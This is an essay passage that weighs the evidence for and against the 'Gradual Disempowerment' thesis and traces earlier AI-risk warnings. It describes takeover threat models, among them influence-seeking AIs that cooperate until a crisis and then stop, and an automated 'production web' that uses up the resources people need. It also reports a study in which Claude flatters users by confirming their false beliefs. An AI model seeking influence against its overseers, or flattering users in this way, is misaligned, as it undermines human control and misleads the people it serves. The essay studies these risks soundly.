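Most of this fall came before generative AI. In Phillips's chart, the share has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010, so about 7 of the 11 points lost since 2000 were lost long before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. AI may explain some of the one-point drop during 2026, but so may the causes of the earlier decline.

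The money that workers aren't getting is going to corporations and investors, according to CBS News' *This number helps explain why many Americans are down on the economy*. Crosby notes that US corporate profits rose by $400.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026, after rising by $74.4 billion in the first. People own those corporations, directly or through funds, so the figures fit Davidson's expectation that wealth will become more concentrated among humans, and don't show income shifting away from humans.

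The paper's milder scenario, relative disempowerment, also starts with a falling labour share. In the third quarter, output rose at an annual rate of 4.9% and hourly pay at 1.0% after inflation, while hours worked didn't change. Workers could buy slightly more, but they received a smaller share of what they produced. The early stages of the scenario would look like this, but so would an ordinary quarter of strong profits.

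### Fewer jobs for beginners

The best data on AI and American jobs comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed set of firms, with 3.5 to 5 million employees in total, from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could help with or do, and compared workers of different ages.

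The study found no widespread job losses. Employment in the sample grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Employment of young workers in the more exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones. A year earlier, the shortfall was 15%. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

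Firms mostly created the gap by hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them, and base pay didn't adjust in the same way. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do a task for them, while employment was flat or rising where people mostly use it to help with their own work. One would expect this pattern if AI were the cause, and it is harder to explain by high interest rates or remote work.

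Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI is the cause. Occupations more and less exposed to AI had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, and it is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data. The ADP sample also has too many large firms and leaves out firms that opened or closed during the period.

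*Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France post by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, similarly found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in AI-exposed occupations since late 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29, and Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports a 28% fall in junior hiring for office jobs. But fewer contracts were also ending, which can keep a firm from shrinking when it hires less, and firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from others in total employment.

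Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that studies using other data and methods have found a range of results. DG Trésor, the French Treasury, concluded that studies can't yet determine AI's total effect on employment, partly because most firms have adopted little AI.

The hiring studies are most relevant to the paper's point about anticipatory disinvestment in human skills. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may replace book knowledge while making experience more valuable. That would help experienced workers today, but a firm that hires fewer beginners will have fewer experienced workers in ten years, and may then need AI for work that people could have learned to do.

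Even a perfect measurement of AI's effect on hiring wouldn't show whether people are losing influence. A bank could keep all its loan officers while they approve whatever an AI recommends, and the employment figures wouldn't change. People can also have influence without a job, as retired people do. Politicians compete for their votes and are afraid to cut their pensions. This counts against the paper's argument but doesn't refute it, because pensioners live in states that still depend on younger people's work, and they won many of their rights when those states depended on their work too.

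### Whether states neglect people they don't need

Oil-rich countries provide the closest thing to a test of the paper's claim about the state. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people who pay no tax participate less in politics, and that rulers can use oil money to keep elites and the army loyal. Political scientists have studied this for decades and still disagree about whether the effect exists and how large it is.

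In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after accounting for income and other differences. He found at least tentative support for three explanations. Governments with oil can keep taxes low and spending high, which reduces public demand for a say in government. They can also afford more repression. And because oil wealth doesn't move people into industrial and service jobs, it may not produce the educated, organised workers who have pushed for democracy elsewhere. The last explanation is particularly close to the argument in "Gradual Disempowerment", since AI could remove people from such jobs.

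In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo reached the opposite conclusion. They objected that comparing Saudi Arabia with Denmark can't show what oil did to Saudi Arabia, which might have been a monarchy anyway. They instead tracked individual countries over time, using data going back to the nineteenth century, to see whether each became less democratic as it relied more on oil and minerals. In general, the countries did not, and some of the results suggested that resources helped democracy.

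Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that oil's effect on democracy changed during this long period. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then took control of the industry, and from that point oil wealth did make a transition to democracy less likely. If they are right, the effect depends on whether the state itself collects the money, and a state that taxes AI companies heavily would be collecting it.

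It would be a mistake to treat any of this as strong support for the paper.

Of the political effects attributed to oil wealth, the one that has held up best is that it helps authoritarian governments survive. The evidence that it destroys established democracies is weaker. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. AI revenue would arrive first in countries that already hold elections, so Norway may be a better comparison than Saudi Arabia, although Norway still needs its citizens' work and taxes.

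The Gulf states also complicate the paper's claim because being needed there isn't enough to give people influence. Their economies depend heavily on migrant workers, who have very few political rights, while citizens whose work matters much less receive generous benefits. The paper's supporters could answer that each migrant is easy to replace, and that they expect AI to weaken everyone's position in the same way.

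### What people hand over to chatbots

*Who's in Charge* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) reports in full Anthropic's study of 1.5 million Claude conversations, the most direct evidence on whether people give up their judgement to AI. Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, two of the six people who wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, wrote the report with two Anthropic researchers. Neither pair is neutral, since Douglas and Duvenaud had already argued that disempowerment is a serious risk and the other two worked for the company that sells Claude.

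The conversations took place between 12 and 19 December 2025. A small Claude model first removed irrelevant ones, such as those that were purely technical. A larger model then graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on three kinds of risk: that the user would come away with false beliefs, would let the AI decide what is right and wrong, or would let it make personal decisions for them. To protect privacy, the researchers read summaries instead of the conversations. On a test set, more than 95% of the larger model's grades were within one level of a human's, which is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale.

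Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). The other two kinds were rarer, though each appeared in more than one in 10,000. Moderate or severe risk appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software.

These figures cover conversations in which harm could happen. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that it had happened, and found that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and taken actions they seemed to regret in 0.018%. Some users sent a partner or relative a message the AI had written and came back to say "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret following advice may never tell the chatbot.

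A rate per conversation is also a poor guide to how many people are affected. The severe cases are probably concentrated among a relatively small number of people in distress, but the study couldn't follow anyone from one conversation to the next. If the cases were spread evenly, someone who had three conversations a day would have a severe one about every 14 months.

The most important result for the dispute is that, in a separate set of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk received a higher proportion of thumbs-up ratings than average. Claude usually created the risk of false beliefs by agreeing with what the user already thought, and rarely by making something up. Users who had apparently adopted a false belief also gave above-average ratings, but those who had acted against their own values gave lower ones.

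This supports Byrnes's point that people may prefer an AI that doesn't tell them what they need to hear. Greenblatt expected people to ask where things were heading and act on the answer, which is harder if they reward an AI for agreeing with them. He could reply that an AI that flatters its users isn't aligned, so better alignment would remove the fault the study describes. But training may not remove it by default. Sharma and colleagues had one of the models that score Claude's answers in training choose among up to 32 replies, and the harmful kind of reply became neither much more nor much less common.

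Still, the low rates give the critics some support, because most people seem to use Claude without giving up their own judgement. The study covers only consumers of one company's product, so it can't show how a minister or chief executive behaves when an AI adviser contradicts them. Sharma and colleagues suggest a possible link to the larger scenario. People will probably have to compete with human-AI teams before they compete with AIs alone, and if the humans in the winning teams mostly pass on the AI's decisions, work could stop reflecting human values even while people still do it.

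### Whether people notice and respond

The paper's critics often expect the public to object before it is too late. In a 2025 French survey that DG Trésor cites, 62% thought AI put jobs at risk. Some people have already objected, though AI has not yet caused widespread job losses. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, a critique of scenarios like the paper's, gives examples including hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage AI systems by corrupting their training data, and the 2023 strike in which Hollywood writers demanded rules on the use of AI.

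The protests are only weak evidence against the paper, because Jedlička himself judges them too small to stop the spread of AI. He thinks they could grow, particularly if they combine with other grievances such as surveillance and censorship.

The protests also can't show whether people would respond to a loss of influence itself. A lost job is easy to see and resent, whereas relative disempowerment could come with rising incomes and better services. The protests can't show whether the response will last either, because today's protesters still have the leverage that "Gradual Disempowerment" predicts people will lose. Laws that pass and then survive several years of lobbying would be much better evidence against the paper than strikes or surveys.

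### A missing social mechanism

Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences' Institute of Philosophy, argues that gradual scenarios leave out most of what societies do when technology threatens people. He criticises both *Gradual Disempowerment* and a related scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller harms from AI build up until society collapses. He thinks both treat technology as the main force in history and people as onlookers.

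Jedlička's most precise objection is that the feedback in these scenarios always makes the danger worse, as when companies spend their AI profits on lobbying. The scenarios leave out people who grow angrier as they lose out and then slow the process down. He also expects countries to diverge rather than follow a single worldwide slide, because the European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party has more control over companies.

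Jedlička proposes several ways that people's reactions to AI could change the course of events. People act on what they believe AI will do, whether or not they are right, much as a rumour can cause a run on a healthy bank. Those who lose work may organise, and may do so better than earlier displaced workers because many are highly skilled. People whose income depends on AI may organise against them. Psychologists have found that people who feel they are losing a freedom often try to regain it. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for the point at which such reactions to expected AI become strong enough to redirect its development, possibly before the AI arrives.

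Jedlička fairly criticizes the paper for discussing conflict so little, but not all of his examples support his argument. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers did the same in the 1830s, but as he acknowledges, the direct effects were often short-lived. The paper also argues that revolts might fail because AI could help governments predict and suppress them. Jedlička thinks this assumption needs more support, but he concedes that a suppressed revolt could strengthen those in power, and that events might follow the paper's scenario for a long time before unrest interrupted them.

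"Gradual Disempowerment" does propose a mechanism, which is competition. It cites Allan Dafoe's argument that people can be free to make uncompetitive choices while economic and military rivalry still determines which choices survive. This mechanism applies to companies and states, and can't be used to predict when citizens will organise or whether they will win.

### What a formal model would need

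Some formal models of AI's future leave out resistance by design. Jedlička cites one by Ishizaki and Sugiyama in which AI improves itself until it far surpasses people. The model assumes "no external disruptions" apart from limited resources. Krueger's two-team model similarly includes competitors but no public that could restrain them both.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter's threshold model (1978), which Jedlička also cites, does describe how people come to act together. In one example, 100 people are in a square, and each will join a riot once enough others have. One needs nobody else, the next needs one other person, the next needs two, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, the second follows, and soon all 100 have joined. But if the second person needs two others instead, the first riots alone, even though the two crowds are almost identical.

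If political resistance to AI works like this, surveys of public anger won't reliably predict it, and a long quiet period is weak evidence that people have accepted their situation. This supports Jedlička's view that unrest could come as a surprise. But the model only describes how many people join in, while the paper's argument is about whether their resistance would matter.

In a simple model of a strike, people do a fraction *h* of all the work, a fraction *m* of them stop working, and the government gives in if output falls by at least 10%. The strike reduces output by *m* × *h*, so it succeeds only if *m* is at least 0.1/*h*.

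| Share of work that people do | Share of workers who must strike |
| --- | --- |
| 60% | 17% |
| 30% | 33% |
| 15% | 67% |
| 10% | 100% |
| Less than 10% | No strike is large enough |

The 10% figure is invented, and a real strike can do more damage than its size suggests if the strikers run something essential, such as the power grid. Elections also work differently from strikes as long as officials respect the result. But the table shows why timing matters to both sides. A strike by a sixth of people might be enough while they still do most of the work, but even a unanimous strike might fail once machines do nearly all of it. Jedlička's argument depends on anger spreading faster than people's leverage declines, while the argument in "Gradual Disempowerment" depends on leverage declining faster than anger spreads.

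### Results that would count against each side

Some data exists for at least three of the measures Kulveit and colleagues proposed for tracking disempowerment. Statistical agencies publish labour's share of income. Sharma and colleagues measured users' emotional attachment to a chatbot and the chatbot's influence on them, and released their grading instructions so that other companies could do the same. Anthropic publishes an index of the tasks people give Claude, which distinguishes tasks where Claude replaces human work from those where it assists. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the index in their employment study.

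Other items on the list would bear more directly on the dispute but are harder to define. They include the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, the amount it spends without supervision, its share of the content people widely consume, and the complexity of new laws. "Gradual Disempowerment" also proposes that economists count AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, which could help resolve its disagreement with Davidson. Under ordinary accounting, an AI's earnings belong to the company that owns it, so the figures would show a human owner receiving the income even if that owner could no longer spend it or redirect the business.

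| Result over several years | Whose view it would weaken |
| --- | --- |
| Labour's share falls sharply, but governments go on expanding ordinary people's rights and services | The paper's authors, who think states serve people largely because they need them |
| Owners can still replace the AIs that run their companies, and do so without losing to competitors | The paper's authors, who expect competition to punish this |
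| Honest AI warns leaders that they are losing control, and they carry on anyway | Greenblatt, who expects self-interest to make them stop |
| AI businesses spend more and more on themselves while owners of every kind receive a shrinking share | Davidson, who expects humans to keep the profits |
| Large, organised groups of displaced workers win no lasting concessions | Jedlička, who expects resistance to change the outcome |

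"Gradual Disempowerment" predicts that living standards will rise in the early stages of relative disempowerment, so rising living standards wouldn't count against it. That makes the theory hard to test while there is still time to act on it. Researchers could test it without waiting for harm by studying whether organisations that have already handed important decisions to AI can take them back when their members, voters or shareholders ask them to.

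## Why this paper took hold when earlier warnings had not

New evidence can't explain why the paper caught on, because most of the data on hiring, wages and chatbot use that bears on gradual disempowerment didn't exist in January 2025. The idea wasn't new either. Kulveit and colleagues trace it to a 2002 article in which Bostrom described evolutionary development slowly eroding humanity's core values, and warned that choices made soon might decide whether this happens. They also cite several later warnings about AI specifically, and acknowledge that a risk in one of them "matches ours".

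At least two of the earlier warnings drew about as many comments on LessWrong as the paper did, or more. But unlike the paper, none of them turned into a subject with its own list of research projects, careers page and news coverage.

### Christiano's slow and sudden failures

In March 2019 Christiano published *What failure looks like*, an essay in two parts. In the slow part, "going out with a whimper", AI is used to pursue goals that are easy to measure. It helps police reduce reported crime more than it helps them prevent crime. Investors get richer on paper while their advisers manipulate them into thinking they are having an effect on the world. People notice and improve the measurements until the improvements become too complicated for human reasoning. In the sudden part, "going out with a bang", training produces some AI systems that seek influence. They make themselves useful until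 a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack sets off a cascade of failures, and then they stop cooperating.

Much of the 2025 argument is already in the slow part of Christiano's scenario. Countries that try to slow down fall behind economically and militarily, people get richer for a while, and there may be no moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong. But Christiano was describing what happens if people fail to solve intent alignment, so that AI systems don't try to do what their operators want, and "Gradual Disempowerment" doesn't assume that failure.

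Christiano's essay did very well on LessWrong, where it has a score of 437 and 55 comments, including one from Jan Kulveit. The site's editors also curated it. The essay reached the general press too, with Vox writing that the slow part "envisions human irrelevance, as we become agents of machines we created".

Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk, complained in the comments that Vox had missed the robot armies. Christiano agreed that he had miscommunicated how the story ends. He expected AI to take over by force perhaps a year after events got out of control. He wrote that if there were a Dyson sphere (a structure that captures a star's energy) in 2050, it wasn't clear that anyone would care what had happened in 2048 and 2049. A national news site had already run a story about people becoming irrelevant without a robot war, but Christiano treated it as partly a misunderstanding.

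Other readers found the slow part unclear. In *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, one was "somewhat confused" about why it was likely enough to worry about, and raised three objections without claiming that any was decisive. Another spent about 70 hours trying to describe it in more detail, because it seemed vaguer than the sudden part.

The paper misdescribes Christiano's essay. In the January 2025 version, Kulveit and colleagues write that he "makes the case that sudden disempowerment is unlikely", then quote a passage of his that ends with the words "sudden breakdowns". Christiano had rejected one sudden scenario, in which a single malicious AI takes its creators by surprise, but he thought a slow decline could end in a rapid collapse of human control. Greenblatt pointed out the mistake in the launch thread, and Duvenaud conceded it and promised a correction.

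The mistake makes Christiano's 2019 essay look closer to the paper than it was. Someone relying on the paper's summary would think he had already warned of a slow loss of control instead of a takeover, when he expected the slow loss to lead to a takeover.

### Critch's automated companies

A closer forerunner is Andrew Critch's March 2021 post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In its main story, companies adopt software that recommends business decisions, and managers find that they can let it run their staff directly. Companies that don't do this fall behind. The most automated ones, in industries such as construction and utilities, start trading mainly with each other and switch to digital currencies because human-run banks are too slow. Eventually this "production web" can operate without any company outside it.

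Nobody can stop the web through the courts, because its goods are so cheap that it's hard to show that consumers have suffered. The companies' own boards can't tell whether the companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". Eventually the web uses up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines don't.

Critch then retold the story with different details. In one version engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and in another the banks automate and keep up, but the result is the same each time. He compared this to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front. In the same way, he thought, fixing one AI system or shutting down one company wouldn't change where the economy was heading. It might even be easier to change the whole group's mind than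 to hold back one member.

Christiano and Vanessa Kosoy replied that it was hard to see how this could happen if each AI reliably served its user. Shulman agreed and gave the most concrete version of the objection. He argued that a handful of governments could stop the process by force, and that honest AI advisers would warn those governments' leaders that they were about to die along with everyone else. He thought reasonably good alignment would "eliminate a supermajority of the risk".

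Christiano added that competitors who care only about growth would win very slowly. He estimated that if most people saved 99% of their income and one group saved 95%, the group's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the saving rate, the group's own wealth would have grown about 6,900-fold by then. Its share would have fallen by closer to a third, which makes his point slightly stronger.

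Critch answered with a story about two rival cultures that both want to preserve human values. In one, a subculture that cares only about efficient production grows too gradually for the leaders to react. It makes that culture more productive, so the other has to let a similar subculture grow to keep up. Neither culture's original values survive, although the AI systems did what the people in the subcultures wanted. Krueger's two-team model, which he used to argue against Greenblatt four years later, has nearly the same structure.

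The 2021 post attracted attention. It has 271 points and 64 comments, according to Critch's LessWrong page, more comments than the paper's thread had by April 2025. One reviewer called it one of the most important posts ever written on AI doom scenarios and made every person they mentored study it. But the reviewer doubted that large companies have to be as efficient as Critch assumed, since they can waste money for a long time and still survive, and customers can object to what they do. Another reader thought the post was well written but a distraction because, in their view, the biggest problems do involve AI systems with goals of their own.

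Critch didn't expect to change many minds. Christiano said he was sceptical of most of the technical work Critch recommended, and Critch replied that such scepticism was a major reason the subject would probably stay neglected among existential risk researchers for at least three to five years. "Gradual Disempowerment" came out a little under four years later. It cites three other works by Critch but not this post.

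### Four more warnings, 2023 to 2024

Kulveit and colleagues write that one risk "matches ours" in a 2023 taxonomy of large-scale AI risks by Critch and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI. In the passage they quote, institutions gradually hand control to AI because automation makes them faster and because fully automated companies close deals more quickly with one another, while people can't agree on when to slow down. Critch and Russell reused the production web as their example and called for foresight and coordination by regulators. But their taxonomy had several other categories, so this risk got only part of the reader's attention.

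Also in 2023, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. He argued that evolutionary pressures favour selfish species, probably including future AIs, and that this may lead to human extinction. His title states its conclusion more bluntly than the 2025 paper's title does. *Gradual Disempowerment* devotes one sentence to his paper.

Atoosa Kasirzadeh's 2024 article distinguishes "decisive" AI catastrophes from "accumulative" ones. In her main scenario, manipulation, security threats, surveillance and loss of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights together weaken society until some event makes it collapse. The article found an academic readership. Jedlička chose it and *Gradual Disempowerment* as the two accounts that best represent gradual scenarios, and analysed both in depth. But *Gradual Disempowerment* attributes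 catastrophe to institutions that may be working very well and no longer need people, rather than to accumulated damage.

Critch returned to the subject in October 2024 with a forecast. He gave an additional 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control of the Earth to AGI and die out as a result. He placed 40 of those percentage points between 2030 and 2040, with the last survivors dying between 2040 and 2050. The cause would be the automation of enough industries to sustain an economy without people, which he called "industrial dehumanization".

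Critch published this forecast in a post called *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*. It got 188 points on LessWrong and 47 on the EA Forum, where Kulveit's post launching the paper got about 45 three months later. Because of its title, anyone who wasn't interested in Critch's career or in medical software probably missed the forecast.

### The name

A newcomer can roughly guess the danger from the name "gradual disempowerment", but not from "robust agent-agnostic process". Some earlier names were also good, though. In 2016 Scott Alexander called a network of companies that runs without humans an "ascended economy", and Christiano's "whimper" is at least as easy to remember. Mowshowitz had tried calling the danger the "Phase 2" problem, but had explained it "with little success".

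Earlier warnings also had catchy phrases, but "gradual disempowerment" may have done better because it describes what happens to people, whereas "production web" and "ascended economy" describe economic systems. It was also the title of the paper and the name of the website, so anyone who heard the phrase could find the argument. Critch's "production web" and "industrial dehumanization" each appeared in a text with a different title.

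There is good evidence that the phrase spread. Greenblatt used it in the title of a post about remedies while doubting that the danger was as bad as "Gradual Disempowerment" claimed, and newsletter writers used it without defining it. There is less evidence that the argument spread too. Futurism's article of October 2026 used the scenario to discuss people who let chatbots think for them, which is mostly a different problem. A name that ordinary readers think they understand can spread further than a technical one, but they can also apply it to a different problem.

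### One argument for three systems

Kulveit and colleagues describe their contribution as a generalization of earlier research, which had examined how AI might affect single systems. For example, the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz wrote about income in 2018, and Levin Brinkmann and colleagues wrote about culture in 2023. "Gradual Disempowerment" covers the economy, culture and the state in one argument and tries to show that none of them can be relied on to correct failures in the others.

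Covering the economy, culture and the state together may have helped "Gradual Disempowerment" persuade specialists. Kulveit had noticed people passing the problem from one system to the next, which is harder to do when the argument covers all three. But earlier warnings had also covered more than one system. Christiano's account of a slow failure included companies, investors, the police and legislators, and Kasirzadeh covered security and civil rights as well as the economy.

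Readers who liked the paper also tended to pick out one part of it. Davidson valued the discussion of culture but found the one about the state unconvincing. 80,000 Hours introduced its interview with a point about democracy, and Mowshowitz thought the argument didn't need all six claims. If people had shared the paper because of how it combined its claims, more of them would probably have mentioned the combination. It more likely made the paper harder to dismiss once someone had decided to read it.

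### No need for a hostile AI

People who doubt that a machine would scheme against them may find it easier to imagine losing influence to software that works as intended. This could help explain why economists and journalists took an interest. Futurism, for example, quoted the paper's statement that no deliberate power grab by AI is necessary.

But nobody has asked readers what persuaded them, and Critch's experience suggests that the absence of a hostile AI can also make a warning less persuasive. He wrote in 2021 that he would tell stories in which "no single source of human or automated agency is the cause". Christiano, Kosoy and Shulman objected to exactly this, and the alignment researchers who might have developed the idea mostly kept working on intent alignment. So the absence of a hostile AI had been an obstacle among AI safety researchers. It may have become an advantage in 2025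 only because the paper reached more people outside that group.

### The authors

Duvenaud had led the "alignment evals" team at Anthropic, as Wiblin told his listeners, so it would have been hard to claim he didn't understand the standard problem of AI escaping control.

Earlier warnings had prominent authors too. Christiano had helped pioneer the training of AI from human feedback, the technique behind modern chatbots, and Russell was better known than anyone who wrote "Gradual Disempowerment". Krueger co-wrote both that paper and the 2020 report that called for research on the side effects of many interacting AI systems. His reputation will have grown in the five years between them, but probably not enough to explain the difference in their reception.

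The authors' follow-up work seems more important. Their workshop, list of research projects and mentoring gave readers who wanted to work on the problem somewhere to start. Critch's 2021 post had ended by pointing researchers towards multi-agent learning, which Christiano doubted would help, and by 2024 Critch was explaining why he worked in healthcare technology. Six people can do more follow-up work than one, though it isn't possible to say how much it contributed to the paper's reception.

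### The format

A reviewer of Critch's 2021 post thought Eric Drexler had made the same point in his earlier work on AI services, but that this work was "completely unreadable and so no one cared", whereas Critch's post was well written.

Bad writing may keep an argument from spreading, and the paper's website and short summary fit this theory. But several earlier warnings were also readable and still didn't become a field. Christiano's essay is easy to read and takes ten minutes, according to LessWrong. Critch's post takes 22 minutes, and much of it consists of stories.

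"Gradual Disempowerment" was a formal paper from the start, which may have helped it attract early interest. Its publication at ICML can't explain that interest, because Cowen, Todd and Mowshowitz had all written about the paper months earlier. Mowshowitz hoped it had explained the problem more formally and "credibly" than he had. He is only one witness, but he was well placed to notice a difference because he had tried to make the same case in blog posts.

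Even his evidence is mixed. Later in the same review, after discussing Cowen's reply, he wrote that "communication failed once again". Russell, Hendrycks and Kasirzadeh had also all written formal papers.

### Timing

Outside conditions had also changed, which makes every other explanation harder to test. In 2021 Critch had to ask his readers to imagine software that could manage a company. By January 2025 AI companies were selling agents that could carry out tasks, and five days before the paper appeared, OpenAI released one that could operate a web browser. That same week President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI, which made it harder to assume that governments would manage the transition. Expected dates had also moved closer. Critch spoke of "this century" in 2021 and mostly of the 2030s in 2024. Within months of the paper's release, people were also using another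 name, the "intelligence curse", for a similar worry, which suggests that interest in the subject had grown regardless of the name. But Critch's healthcare post appeared under nearly the same conditions and didn't have the same effect, so good timing alone was probably not enough.

Duvenaud has said that the laboratory staff he asked had no detailed picture of a good future after AGI. If they were typical, the paper raised a question that the people building AI had not answered and would soon have to. They must have lacked an answer in 2021 too, but the question was easier to postpone then. His remark is informal evidence from someone who already thought the question was neglected, and it doesn't show that the staff read the paper or changed their plans.

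### How much changed

A sceptic could say that the paper acquired a name and some publicity but did little to advance the argument. Greenblatt's first comment on it only pointed to what Christiano and Kosoy had written years earlier. He later described leaders asking honest AI for advice and acting on it to save themselves, which closely resembles what Shulman described in 2021. Davidson described a few dozen powerful people who can punish one another for breaking agreements, a group similar to Shulman's handful of governments.

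Kulveit and colleagues must have known about this side of the debate, since they thank Shulman first in a list of people whose conversations and feedback helped them. Yet Duvenaud agreed after publication that the paper had not directly addressed the obvious objection that people would use aligned AI to protect themselves. The 2025 thread therefore had to discuss again what the 2021 thread had already covered.

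The leading critics weren't persuaded in 2021 or in 2025, when Greenblatt, Davidson and Cowen all kept their main objections. In some respects the paper's authors moved towards the critics. Duvenaud, for example, called gradual disempowerment perhaps an extension of the alignment problem. Davidson's attempt to write the best version of the scenario was the most generous thing a critic did, but it had a precedent in 2021, when Christiano published a new failure story of his own that linked to Critch's post from a week earlier.

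"Gradual Disempowerment" did little better than Critch at convincing the experts who had rejected earlier versions of the argument, but it did much better at getting other people to work on the question. Greenblatt considered the danger overstated but still proposed policies to reduce it. Two of the paper's authors worked with researchers at Anthropic to study disempowerment in chatbot conversations. Writers in academic philosophy and law began to treat gradual scenarios as a class they could extend or criticise. Jedlička, for example, discusses a scenario by Krook, who refers directly to the gradual hypothesis and expects a "slow and irrevocable decline" in human autonomy until people lose control of society.

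Some of this might have happened without the paper. Critch had predicted at least three to five years of neglect, and the neglect began to end within that period, but this could have happened simply because researchers took the problem more seriously as AI improved. Nobody can isolate the cause from one success and half a dozen earlier attempts that differ from it in many ways. The name and the authors' continued work fit best as explanations, because the earlier texts mostly lacked both. Even so, they would have helped much less in 2019, when few people had used an AI system that could do any part of their job.
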